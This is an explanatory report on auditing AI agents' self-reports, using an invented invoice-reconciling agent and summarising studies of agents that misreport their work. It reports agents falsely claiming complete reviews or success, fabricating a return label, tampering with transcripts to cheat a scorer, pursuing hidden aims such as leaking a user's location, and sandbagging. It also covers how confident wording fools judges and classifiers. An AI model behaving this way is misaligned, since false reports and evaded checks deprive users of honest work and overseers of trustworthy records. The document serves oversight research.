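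The article doesn't specify which records would confirm or refute a particular claim, or who should write them. A company might therefore comply by using a log that its harness writes about itself, and an auditor still couldn't confirm that the log was complete. Technical standards may fill some of this gap. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by late August, and a European logging standard was awaiting approval in September. Until standards specify which records are needed and who writes them, a company that buys an agent should probably ask its supplier which of the agent's actions another system records, and how to obtain those records.

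### From conduct to intent

If the overseer has independent records of every message to and from the model, every email and every change to the ledger, they can establish that the agent left invoice 2041 off the list at 11:42, then wrote "duplicate of 2038", and emailed the list at 11:50. The records prove that the model gave this reason, but the reason may still be false.

ISA 580's tests of a stated intention have the same limit, because an auditor who applies them is still inferring what managers intend.

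A series of actions can support a stronger inference than any one of them. If the accounts agent tries once to change a supplier's bank details, it may have confused two fields. If the database refuses, and the agent then tries the same change through an import file and later asks a helper agent to make it, the agent is much more likely to be set on making the change than to be confused. The overseer can reach that conclusion without believing anything the agent wrote. To find out whether the agent was following a hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF or had misread a genuine request from the controller, the overseer would also have to check what the agent had read before its first attempt.

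## Finding false statements in an agent's report of its work

When the accounts agent finishes, it writes a final report: "All 340 March invoices reconciled, nine exceptions sent to the controller." The agent is claiming that it did what it declared it would do. An overseer who accepts the claim records in the agent's history that the run matched its declaration, and trusts the next declaration a little more.

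A false report therefore makes the agent's history inaccurate, as well as the account of that run. Suppose the agent departs from its declaration in 10 of 100 runs but reports only two of these departures. A history compiled from its reports would show a departure rate of 2% instead of 10%. Adding more runs wouldn't correct the rate if the errors nearly always favour the agent.

### Error, fraud and scepticism

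Auditors distinguish error from fraud by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. This distinction appears in both the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, and the PCAOB's *AS 2401*. Under both standards, auditors look for misstatements and leave others to decide whether anyone broke the law.

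Intent still matters to an auditor because people who commit fraud usually try to hide it. The PCAOB standard warns that procedures that find errors well may miss fraud, since someone may have forged a document or agreed on a false story with a colleague. If the accounts agent skips an invoice by accident, the ledger will probably still list it as unmatched, and a simple count will reveal it. An agent that wanted to hide the skipped invoice could mark it "matched", and the count would not reveal it.

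Both standards require professional scepticism, which means questioning the evidence and assessing it critically. Under AS 2401, auditors must remain sceptical whatever their past experience with the company and whatever they believe about its managers' honesty. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that weaker scepticism may make auditors less likely to detect fraud. So 300 accurate reports might justify checking fewer of the accounts agent's reports, but not checking none. AS 2401 also suggests surprise procedures, such as counting stock on an unexpected date. Similarly, an overseer can wait until the agent has written its reports before choosing which ones to check.

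According to AS 2401, three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs. Someone has an incentive or is under pressure, weak controls provide an opportunity, and the person can rationalize the act. For the accounts agent, the pressure might be an instruction to finish before Friday's month-end close, and the opportunity might be that nobody reads the mail server's log. An auditor can use these conditions to decide where to look, but they don't prove fraud, and neither does a missing contract, which may just be in the wrong file.

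### Claiming a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents report work that their own transcripts show they did not do. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files and state how it scoped the review. In one of the five scenarios, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and in another it checks a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three it reviews code, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The files fit within every model's context, and the instructions do not pressure the agent or encourage it to lie.

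A program searched each transcript for lines that appear in only one of the files. It counted a file as covered if even one such line from that file had reached the model. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the agent's report alongside the list of files the agent had missed, and judged whether the report claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or did neither.

The researchers tested 12 models, with 20 runs of each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

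| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%), and their reports were misleading in 622 of those (80.4%). That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but it didn't mention the missed files in another 54. An overseer who checked only for false statements would have thought it fairly honest.

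These figures show that a report disclosing no gaps is weak evidence of a complete review. If none of the 366 complete reviews came with an admission of gaps, then 988 reports disclosed no gap, and 37% of those were for complete reviews. An overseer who knew the overall rate would have put the chance of a complete review at 32% before reading any report.

False claims of completeness also hid worse reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that covered every file missed 32.4%. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second, but this ratio is rough because it pools scenarios of different difficulty. The main reason for the misses was that agents hadn't read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed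 the most defects (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Like an auditor's finding of a misstatement, this measure needs no finding about intent, because it only compares the report with the transcript.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of helper agents. Requiring helpers increased the number of complete reviews but did not make the agents' reports more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete didn't disclose the gap.

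The rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. The researchers made the scenarios demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Claiming success when the database disagrees

An agent can also report a result it never achieved. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either.

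Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. A program compared the final database state with what each task required and found 1,730 failures. Advani then labeled each failed conversation by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim success or admit failure. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. Across all conversations, agents falsely reported success in about 10.3% of airline and retail conversations and 0.4% of telecom ones.

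In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them. ISA 240 similarly describes fraud deterrence in human organizations as persuading people not to commit fraud because they are likely to be caught and punished.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, even though the telecom figure rests on just 15 cases, because those are 15 out of 442 failures. Labelling probably doesn't explain it either, since counting every ambiguous telecom message as a false success would raise the share only to about 21%. The larger problem is that only one domain was of this kind, and it differed from the others in more than who could check. Telecom agents spent much of their time troubleshooting devices, and it may be more natural to admit failure over a phone that still doesn't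 work than over a refund.

Even if the checking caused the difference, it may have worked by correcting agents rather than deterring them. A customer who can see that the phone is still offline will probably say so, and the agent then learns of the failure before it writes its last message. Announcing that someone will check a random sample of reports next week should help the accounts agent's overseer if agents are deterred, but if they are only corrected, the check has to happen before the agent reports. Advani makes no causal claim and suggests studying more environments of this kind. A better test would give the same tasks to agents whose customers can or can't check the result, and separately vary whether the agent knows if its customer can check.

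### Detecting a false report from its wording

Checking every report against a database takes work, but an overseer who instead judges reports by how they read may miss the false ones. People are bad at spotting other people's lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly classified statements as lies or truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

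Computers do somewhat better with company executives. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) analysed what chief executives and finance directors said in calls about quarterly results. It labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to that period's accounts. Models based on the kinds of words the executives used beat a random guess by 6% to 16% on calls that were not used to build them. This accuracy might help an auditor decide which company to examine first, but it is far too low to support an accusation. The labels are also imperfect, because some executives may not have known the figures were wrong, and others may have lied without being caught.

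Many companies would ask another model to judge whether an agent's work succeeded. Advani tested five such judges using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

No judge scored above 0.64 on the customer-service conversations under any of five sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score when Advani hid the agent's last message. Giving it the full task specification, which even the agent didn't have, did not help. The judges also included GPT-4o and o3-mini. All five judges are now old, so current models may do better.

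Confident language seems to have influenced the judges' ratings. Advani paired failed runs in which the agent claimed success with failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. In roughly 70% to 82% of pairs, the judges rated the run with the admitted failure as more likely to have failed. An agent that failed could therefore get a better score from such a judge by claiming success.

Simple classifiers did much better. They count words and pairs of words and learn from labelled examples which ones accompany false successes. One scored about 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations for a person to read, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms.

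A similar classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email and shopping. But the score doesn't measure how well the classifier separates false claims of success from true ones, which is what an overseer needs. Advani's AppWorld sample contains only failed runs, so the classifier was separating failures the agent had concealed from failures it had admitted. An overseer can already tell those apart by reading the agent's report.

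The classifiers' performance also depends on the type of work. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the score to around 0.8. Both classifiers and judges are also easy to mislead. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of their verdicts flipped.

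The accounts agent's overseer could check a few hundred past reports against the ledger and the mail server's log, then use them to train a classifier to flag likely false claims. The classifier would help the overseer choose, with little effort, which new reports to check first. But if the developer trained the agent to avoid being flagged, the agent might learn to change its wording and keep making the same false claims.

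### Pressure, incentives and opportunity

The fraud standards' risk factors come from research on people. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar conditions affect agents. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict between goals. In one example of opportunity, the system checks only that the attachments are present and accepts the agent's statement that it has reviewed them. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged whether the agent's statements or actions misrepresented the facts it had been given.

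The added conditions increased deception for all nine models and all three kinds of task, by 41.6 percentage points on average. In tasks where the agent used tools and reported the results, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest effect on seven. So an overseer should probably worry more about a line in the agent's instructions such as "we rank agents by the share of invoices they close" than about a stern deadline.

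Adding more temptations sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues combined all four conditions in tasks for Claude Opus 5, its deception rate fell to 19.3%, from 58.7% with an incentive alone, and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model seems to have detected manipulation in the more obvious set-ups. A test that combines several pressures could therefore make an agent look safer than it is in an ordinary job with one subtle incentive.

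Under these conditions, average deception was lowest in coding tasks (37%) and highest in long, multi-step work (87%). The researchers suggest that coding had the lowest rate because tests can expose false claims about code, which would fit the telecom result. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived far more often in coding than in the tool-use tasks, so not every model deceived less when its work could be checked.

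AgentDecept, the benchmark in which a Gemini agent claimed to have deleted emails it hadn't, applies pressure within longer tasks in everyday apps. For example, a notice may threaten the agent's future use, or a file it needs may be corrupt. Across 477 such tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that the share of runs with a misleading report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task has a version without pressure, but the main results don't include rates for those versions, so we can't tell how much of the deception the pressure caused.

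In one of these tasks, agents had to forward an email with a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another made up a return label in a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

The benchmarks disagree sharply about individual models, as these results for two of them show:

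| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: misleading reports under pressure | 0% | 15.0% |
| Xu and colleagues: deception in tool use, without and with added conditions | 9.3%, 36.0% | 2.2%, 36.8% |
| Xu and colleagues: deception in coding, without and with added conditions | 20.4%, 64.4% | 1.6%, 31.7% |
| Smyth and colleagues: misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 59.0% | 94.9% |

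Claude looks better in the first and last rows and worse in the coding row, partly because the benchmarks count different things as deception. Zhang and colleagues count only reports that mislead the user, while Xu and colleagues also count deceptive actions, such as exploiting the tests meant to check the code. A company that reads that a model "deceives in 0% of cases" should ask what counted as deception and then measure false reports on its own tasks.

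### False reports in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real-world sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a model to find episodes where the developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer contradicted it in the next message.

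The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which a developer complained, not of all sessions. The data leave out false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to complain, and problems that developers noticed and fixed without complaining.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes. Some of this growth may come from a shift toward sessions with agents that run from a command line. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes with those agents, compared with 20.4% of episodes with agents built into a code editor. Within each type of agent, the increase was not statistically significant.

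Tang and colleagues also tried to establish why each episode happened, but for 48% of inaccurate reports they couldn't tell from the conversation.

### Carelessness, training or strategy

A false report has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have been careless, for example by losing count of the invoices. Training may have taught it to produce reports that look successful. Or it may be deceiving strategically, which means it internally represents the report as false and makes the claim because it expects the overseer to believe it.

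Smyth and colleagues describe two ways that training could produce the second kind. If the people or models grading an agent can't see what it did, they may prefer a convincing summary to an honest admission, and the agent learns to write convincing summaries. Advani's study shows how this could happen, since its judges gave better scores to agents that concealed a failure than to agents that admitted it. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it reported. Training then never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when the work becomes long or tedious.

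Some direct evidence supports this explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Either the fix didn't carry over to long file reviews or other parts of training counteracted it.

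Evidence of strategic deception is rarer. The clearest case Smyth and colleagues mention is one in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of fabricated tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Carelessness can't explain why an agent would adapt its concealment to what it thinks the overseer will inspect.

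The forged return label is harder to classify. The agent had seen that the attachment was unreadable, so it had the information it needed to report honestly, and inventing a replacement is much more than a counting error. But training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour without any plan to deceive.

An overseer who can rerun the work can test these explanations. Suppose the accounts agent often leaves some invoices unprocessed, and the overseer runs the job several hundred times, ending the instructions in one of three ways each time. The table gives invented figures for the share of unfinished runs that the agent reports as finished.

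| Extra instruction | Careless agent | Agent trained to look successful | Strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Count the invoices you processed before you report" | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| "We will compare your report with the ledger's log" | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The overseer should count false reports only among unfinished runs, because a warning about checks may also make the agent finish more of the work. If the overseer counted them across all runs, that extra effort would look like greater honesty.

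Real results would be less clear. A careless agent told to expect a check might count its invoices more carefully, and so improve in the last row too. Training may also have taught an agent that graders who mention logs punish false claims. It would then respond to the warning out of habit and look strategic. A strategic agent that recognizes the test could report honestly throughout.

Other evidence can help to distinguish between the explanations. A careless agent should sometimes understate its work, such as by reporting 300 invoices when it processed 310, whereas under the other two explanations the errors should nearly always favour the agent. OverclaimBench can't be used to check this, because it puts every complete review in one category and doesn't count reports that understate the work. The reasoning trace may also contain a sentence such as "30 left, but I'll say it's done", which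 would show that the agent had noticed the gap. The overseer can also look for steps whose only use is to hide the problem, such as changing the status of unprocessed invoices to "matched" just before reporting.

The overseer's next step depends on the cause of the false statement. If the accounts agent is careless, the harness can count the invoices and insert the figure into the report instead. If training is the cause, the overseer should expect the same false claims from every agent that uses the model, and ask the developer to fix it. If the agent changed those statuses to hide unfinished work, the overseer should withdraw its write access to the ledger and recheck its earlier runs, including those with correct counts.

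## Asking the agent for a candid account

The accounts agent chooses what goes into its final report, so it can hide 30 skipped invoices by not mentioning them. Once the work stops, an overseer can make that harder by asking, "Which March invoices did you not compare with their orders?"

### What a direct question adds

Asking an agent for a full account means it can't later claim that nobody asked. A representation letter does the same for a manager who left a contract out of the accounts. A refusal to answer is informative if the agent normally answers, and an answer that leaves something out is a false statement that the overseer can check.

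Asking for a candid account matters because agents often mislead without stating anything false. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted, and found that misdirection was more common than false claims. Researchers at Anthropic similarly note that lie detectors can only score assertions, so they miss whatever a model conceals without asserting anything.

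Open-ended requests for candour don't work very well. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent's query had never returned its results, and asked it a question that only those results could answer. The model also had to fill in a structured record with a place for unresolved matters. It reported that nothing was unresolved in 71 of the 100 records, and in 70 in a second run two days later. Yet when Rocchia asked it directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs in the pool the 100 were drawn from.

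Rocchia also made a matching version of each log in which the query did return, and the model declared nothing open in 99 of those 100 records. The likelihood ratio of that declaration is therefore about 0.72 (0.71/0.99). If one run in ten had missing data, reading "nothing remains open" would lower the estimated chance of a gap from 10% to about 7.4%.

The comparison probably makes the direct question look slightly more effective than it is. Rocchia did not ask it about the matching logs, so a model that always answered yes would have scored just as well. The model was also reading a log of work it hadn't done, so it had less to cover up than an agent reporting on itself.

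### Three questions for the accounts agent

The overseer might ask these after every run:

| Question | What it looks for | Where to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "How many March supplier invoices did you compare with both the order and the delivery record? List every one you did not." | Unfinished work | The ledger's log of records opened |
| "List everything you changed or tried to change, and every message you sent or tried to send, that your declaration does not cover." | Undeclared actions | The database and mail server logs |
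| "Choose one. (A) I followed an instruction or pursued an aim that is not in my declaration. (B) I did not. If A, what was it, where did it come from, and what did you do because of it?" | Undeclared aims | The emails, attachments and notes the agent read |

The first question leaves the number blank for the same reason that auditors sometimes leave the balance blank on a bank confirmation.

None of the questions is about whether the agent was honest. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents assess their own conduct after competing with one another. Under neutral conditions they recognized all their deceptive acts, but after being optimized for deception, Gemini recognized only 67% and Qwen 70%. They had reclassified the rest as legitimate tactics. An agent that does this might deny deceiving anyone but still list the email it sent to a supplier.

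The best time to ask is right after the final report, in the same session, while the model still has the whole run in its context. The overseer should use the same wording every time, so that answers from good and bad runs are comparable.

Evasive answers need a scoring rule, and *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a sensible one for agents that have traded on inside knowledge of a merger. A manager asks whether the agent knew about the merger beforehand, and an answer counts as deceptive if it would lead the manager to infer that the agent didn't know, even by omission. By that rule, "I processed the batch carefully" fails as an answer to the first question.

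### How OpenAI trains confessions

An agent whose training rewarded successful-looking reports may answer these questions in the same spirit. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train the answers separately, using a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request as usual, and receives a reward for correctness, style, safety and so on.
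2. A system message asks for a confession, which is a second output about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have satisfied, whether stated or implied. It then assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. That score affects only the training of the confession. Nothing in the confession raises or lowers the reward for the original answer.

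For the accounts agent, the list in step 3 would include matching every invoice, treating differences above $5 as exceptions, and emailing only the controller.

If a model lost its reward for an answer by admitting that it cheated, training would teach it to keep quiet. The admission is therefore rewarded separately, and the reward for the answer is left in place. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and also lets them keep the proceeds. Letting the model keep its reward is less perverse than it sounds, because a judge that missed the cheat would have rewarded the answer anyway.

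An overseer can still act on an admission, for instance by recalling an email or restoring a supplier's bank details. The risk arises if the developer trains the model on those cases and gives lower scores to runs with admissions. The developer should base penalties on mismatches in the independent records, whether or not the agent admitted them.

### Why honesty might earn the most reward

A model that learns to trick the judge of its answers could presumably learn to trick the judge of its confessions too. Barak and colleagues accept that the second judge is no harder to fool, but they argue that confessing honestly is usually an easier way to get the reward than tricking the judge.

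One example is a hard programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully, so faking has the higher expected reward. The model then has to say whether it faked the result. Suppose a false denial would also fool the judge half the time. An honest admission can point to the line of code that fakes the result, so the judge only has to check that line. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

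| | Chance of reward if honest | Chance of reward if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Programming answer | 10% | 50% |
| Confession, if denials fool the judge half the time | 90% | 50% |
| Confession, if the judge believes nearly every denial | 90% | 95% |

The 90% and the last row are invented, and the last row shows where the argument can fail. The argument works only if the judge recognizes true admissions more often than it misses false denials. That seems likely for a faked test, but much less likely for an invoice that the agent left out as a favour to a supplier, because the denial ("it was a duplicate") may be just as easy to document as the admission.

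The researchers tested the argument by deliberately training a model against a weak judge. The model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences with the required number, such as "(12)", whatever their real length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting violations, but the confessions got better, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

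This result is encouraging, although a wrong word count is about the easiest offence to verify once someone has pointed it out. The researchers also didn't repeat the training without confessions, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI's main result is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI defines this rate as the probability that the model breaks its instructions and then doesn't confess. The denominator includes cases where the model behaved well, so the rate is not the share of violations that the model hides. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in one case in ten.

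The average also covers a wide range of results. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, deeplearning.ai's report on the research, when the model misbehaved it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 evaluations and less than half the time in the other. Across five tests of hallucination (making up facts), it correctly confessed in 39.2% of cases and confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened in 11%. More than one in five of its confessions in these tests were therefore mistaken, although this is approximate because the published shares add up to only 95.3%.

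Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Confessions improved in most evaluations but seemed to get worse in one on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In that test, the model learns that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. The researchers read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. The model had admitted submitting wrong answers but hadn't said it did so to stay under the threshold.

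The model admitted what it did but left out why. The paper treats this mostly as a classification problem, but it is a serious gap for anyone interested in intentions. An accounts agent would leave the same gap if it confessed "I omitted invoice 2041" without mentioning the supplier's request.

### Training on trivia, testing on hidden aims

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the follow-up replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

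They then gave the model tasks unrelated to trivia. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though other flights were far cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers told it to keep the second aim confidential and questioned it afterwards.

| | GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
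|---|---|---|
| Detecting that there was a hidden aim (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the aim recovered, across four tasks | 0% | 28% to 100% |

An F1 score combines the share of hidden aims that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The model falsely confessed in 0–1% of runs where it had no hidden aim.

Of the question wordings, asking whether the model was causing harm worked worst, partly because overpriced flights aren't obviously harmful. The best sequence began with a choice between two statements and then moved to open questions, which is why the third question for the accounts agent has that form.

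In a harder version, the instructions gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something. In three of the four tasks, the cover story made no difference to the details recovered. A malicious instruction in a supplier's PDF could also include a cover story, such as "if asked, say the old account was closed".

The training didn't stop the model from pursuing its hidden aims. It taught the model to report what it had been *told* to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. So if the accounts agent admits it was told to change bank details, the overseer still has to find out whether it changed any.

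### Replications and failures

The same training makes a model worse at ordinary work. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested the original method on factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, and the trained model got 43% of them wrong. When they replaced the supplied mistakes with ones the model made on its own, the error rate fell to 11%, close to the untrained model's, but most of the honesty disappeared too. Under instructions to conceal wrong answers, models trained on supplied mistakes confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. For models trained on their own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than without training. The researchers tested two explanations for this result, and neither held up.

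The honest version of the model has to be separate from the working one, because nobody would want an accounts agent that had learned to make mistakes. Li, Phuong and Tan had the trained model answer questions about runs by ordinary GPT-4.1. It still did far better than the untrained model, but the cover stories now worked. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in a removable add-on that is switched off while the model works, so it can't affect the work.

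Most of these tests use models that researchers have instructed or trained to hide something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead studies Chinese models that state falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. Asking for a confession after each answer worked fairly well with one Qwen model, but it also produced more false alarms. A smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Both did better when the researchers presented the answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate. An overseer could try the same with the accounts agent's final report.

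After fine-tuning on general honesty data, the smaller model revealed 73% of the true facts over ten attempts per question, up from 26%. But training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, so some of the gain may come from disrupting the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

### More honest or just more thorough

The case that self-report training makes models more honest is strongest where the untrained model would have lied. Li, Phuong and Tan's untrained model denied its hidden aims every time, and their training seems to have depended on having such dishonesty to correct. When they trained the model only to admit errors they had inserted into its answers, without also training it to make errors, it revealed no details of its hidden aims in any task. GPT-4.1 already judged such errors correctly 99% of the time, so it had almost nothing to learn from this training.

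OpenAI's confessions are harder to interpret. The evaluations encouraged the model to misbehave but gave it no particular reason to lie about it afterwards. Before training, the model often discussed the bad behaviour and said it was unsure whether that behaviour had occurred. After training, it was more likely to list a failed instruction. That is useful, but a model that had become better at checking its work, and no more honest, would show the same improvement. A better test would use a setting where the model lies in its confessions before training. It would also ask the same questions in an ordinary follow-up message from the user, to see whether the special format matters.

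There is some reason to doubt that asking an agent for a candid account produces one. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of honesty techniques, one of which trained models to use a block of text reserved for honest statements. The models still lied in that block about the same facts they lied about elsewhere, and training them to be more honest in general worked at least as well. The idea may still succeed with more training, and OpenAI's researchers want to try it at a larger scale because their method needs no specially built tests.

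### Objections to relying on a confession

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and still leave out what nobody thought to ask. They suggest also reading the reasoning trace, which has no fixed structure and can reveal things nobody expected. The second and third questions for the accounts agent are deliberately broad for the same reason, but Rocchia's results suggest that a reassuring answer is weaker evidence when the question is broader.

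An agent may also fail to report a problem because it is honestly confused. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't noticed. If the accounts agent thinks "March invoices" means invoices that arrived in March, it will sincerely answer that it skipped none. This is probably the least worrying kind of failure, since a count of invoices by date would reveal it. Agents also often know about the problem. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agent's reasoning showed that it recognized the conflict between the test and the specification in 454 of 467 episodes of cheating, although how much agents then told the user varied widely by model.

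It is less clear how far training on known misbehaviour carries over to unknown kinds. Training on trivia did carry over to hidden aims, and *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) found that agents trained to report misbehaviour they were told to commit also reported misbehaviour they were not told to commit. But Li, Phuong and Tan put the hidden aims in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model may be unable to describe an aim it absorbed in training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained an add-on to make models report behaviours they had learned. On a model trained to exploit its graders' biases, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours but never the goal behind them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the same method's success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on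 the behaviour and how the model had acquired it.

This suggests that questioning the accounts agent should be more likely to reveal an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF, which is still in the agent's context, than a habit of favouring large suppliers that it picked up in training.

The judge that scores confessions usually has no access to the truth about what happened. OpenAI regards this as an advantage because it can then train confessions on any task, and a judge can indeed check a specific admission without having the answer in advance. Denials are harder to check, but a developer could include some tasks with complete independent records so that the judge can catch some of the false ones.

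Researchers face a similar problem when they test whether asking for a candid account works. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving show that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B answered yes-or-no questions about its own objectives too unreliably for real audits.

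### Using the answers

The overseer should investigate any admission, because it could be mistaken, or true but incomplete. If the accounts agent says it left out invoice 2041 because the supplier asked it to, the overseer should find the supplier's email, check the invoice, and look at how the agent treated that supplier's other invoices. An admission is also not evidence that the agent will behave differently next time. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes current models as acting abashed when called out, then doing the same thing again.

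A clean set of answers, like a signed letter, only adds to the other evidence. How much it adds depends mainly on how often the agent confesses in bad runs. Suppose again that the agent departs from its task in 2% of runs, with invented confession rates:

| Confesses in bad runs | Confesses in good runs | Chance of a departure after a confession | Chance after a clean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 65% | 0.2% |
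| 90% | 11% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 17% | 1.8% |

A clean answer is useful evidence in the first two rows, but in the third it is only about as informative as a benign declaration. An overseer can estimate the rates for skipped invoices by planting faults in test batches and counting how often the agent confesses. But the overseer doesn't know which row applies to an agent that a hidden instruction has redirected, or to one with an aim that nobody has thought to test, so it is safer to assume the third.

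## Reaching a verdict on one agent's declarations: a worked case

Suppose the accounts agent does 3,000 runs between 1 April and 30 June, each covering one batch of supplier invoices. Before each run, it stores a testable declaration that names the batch, the $5 limit for exceptions and the controller as the only recipient of its email. The model, instructions and tools stay the same all quarter. In July, the company asks an overseer whether the agent keeps to its declarations. The case and its figures are invented.

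### Fixing the claims

The overseer can't usefully audit the claim that "the agent always does what it declares". One email to the wrong colleague in 3,000 runs would refute it, and the company would learn little from that. So before opening any records, the overseer writes three narrower claims:

1. In none of the 3,000 runs did the agent change a supplier's bank details, approve a payment or delete a ledger entry.
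2. In none of them did it email anyone outside the company.
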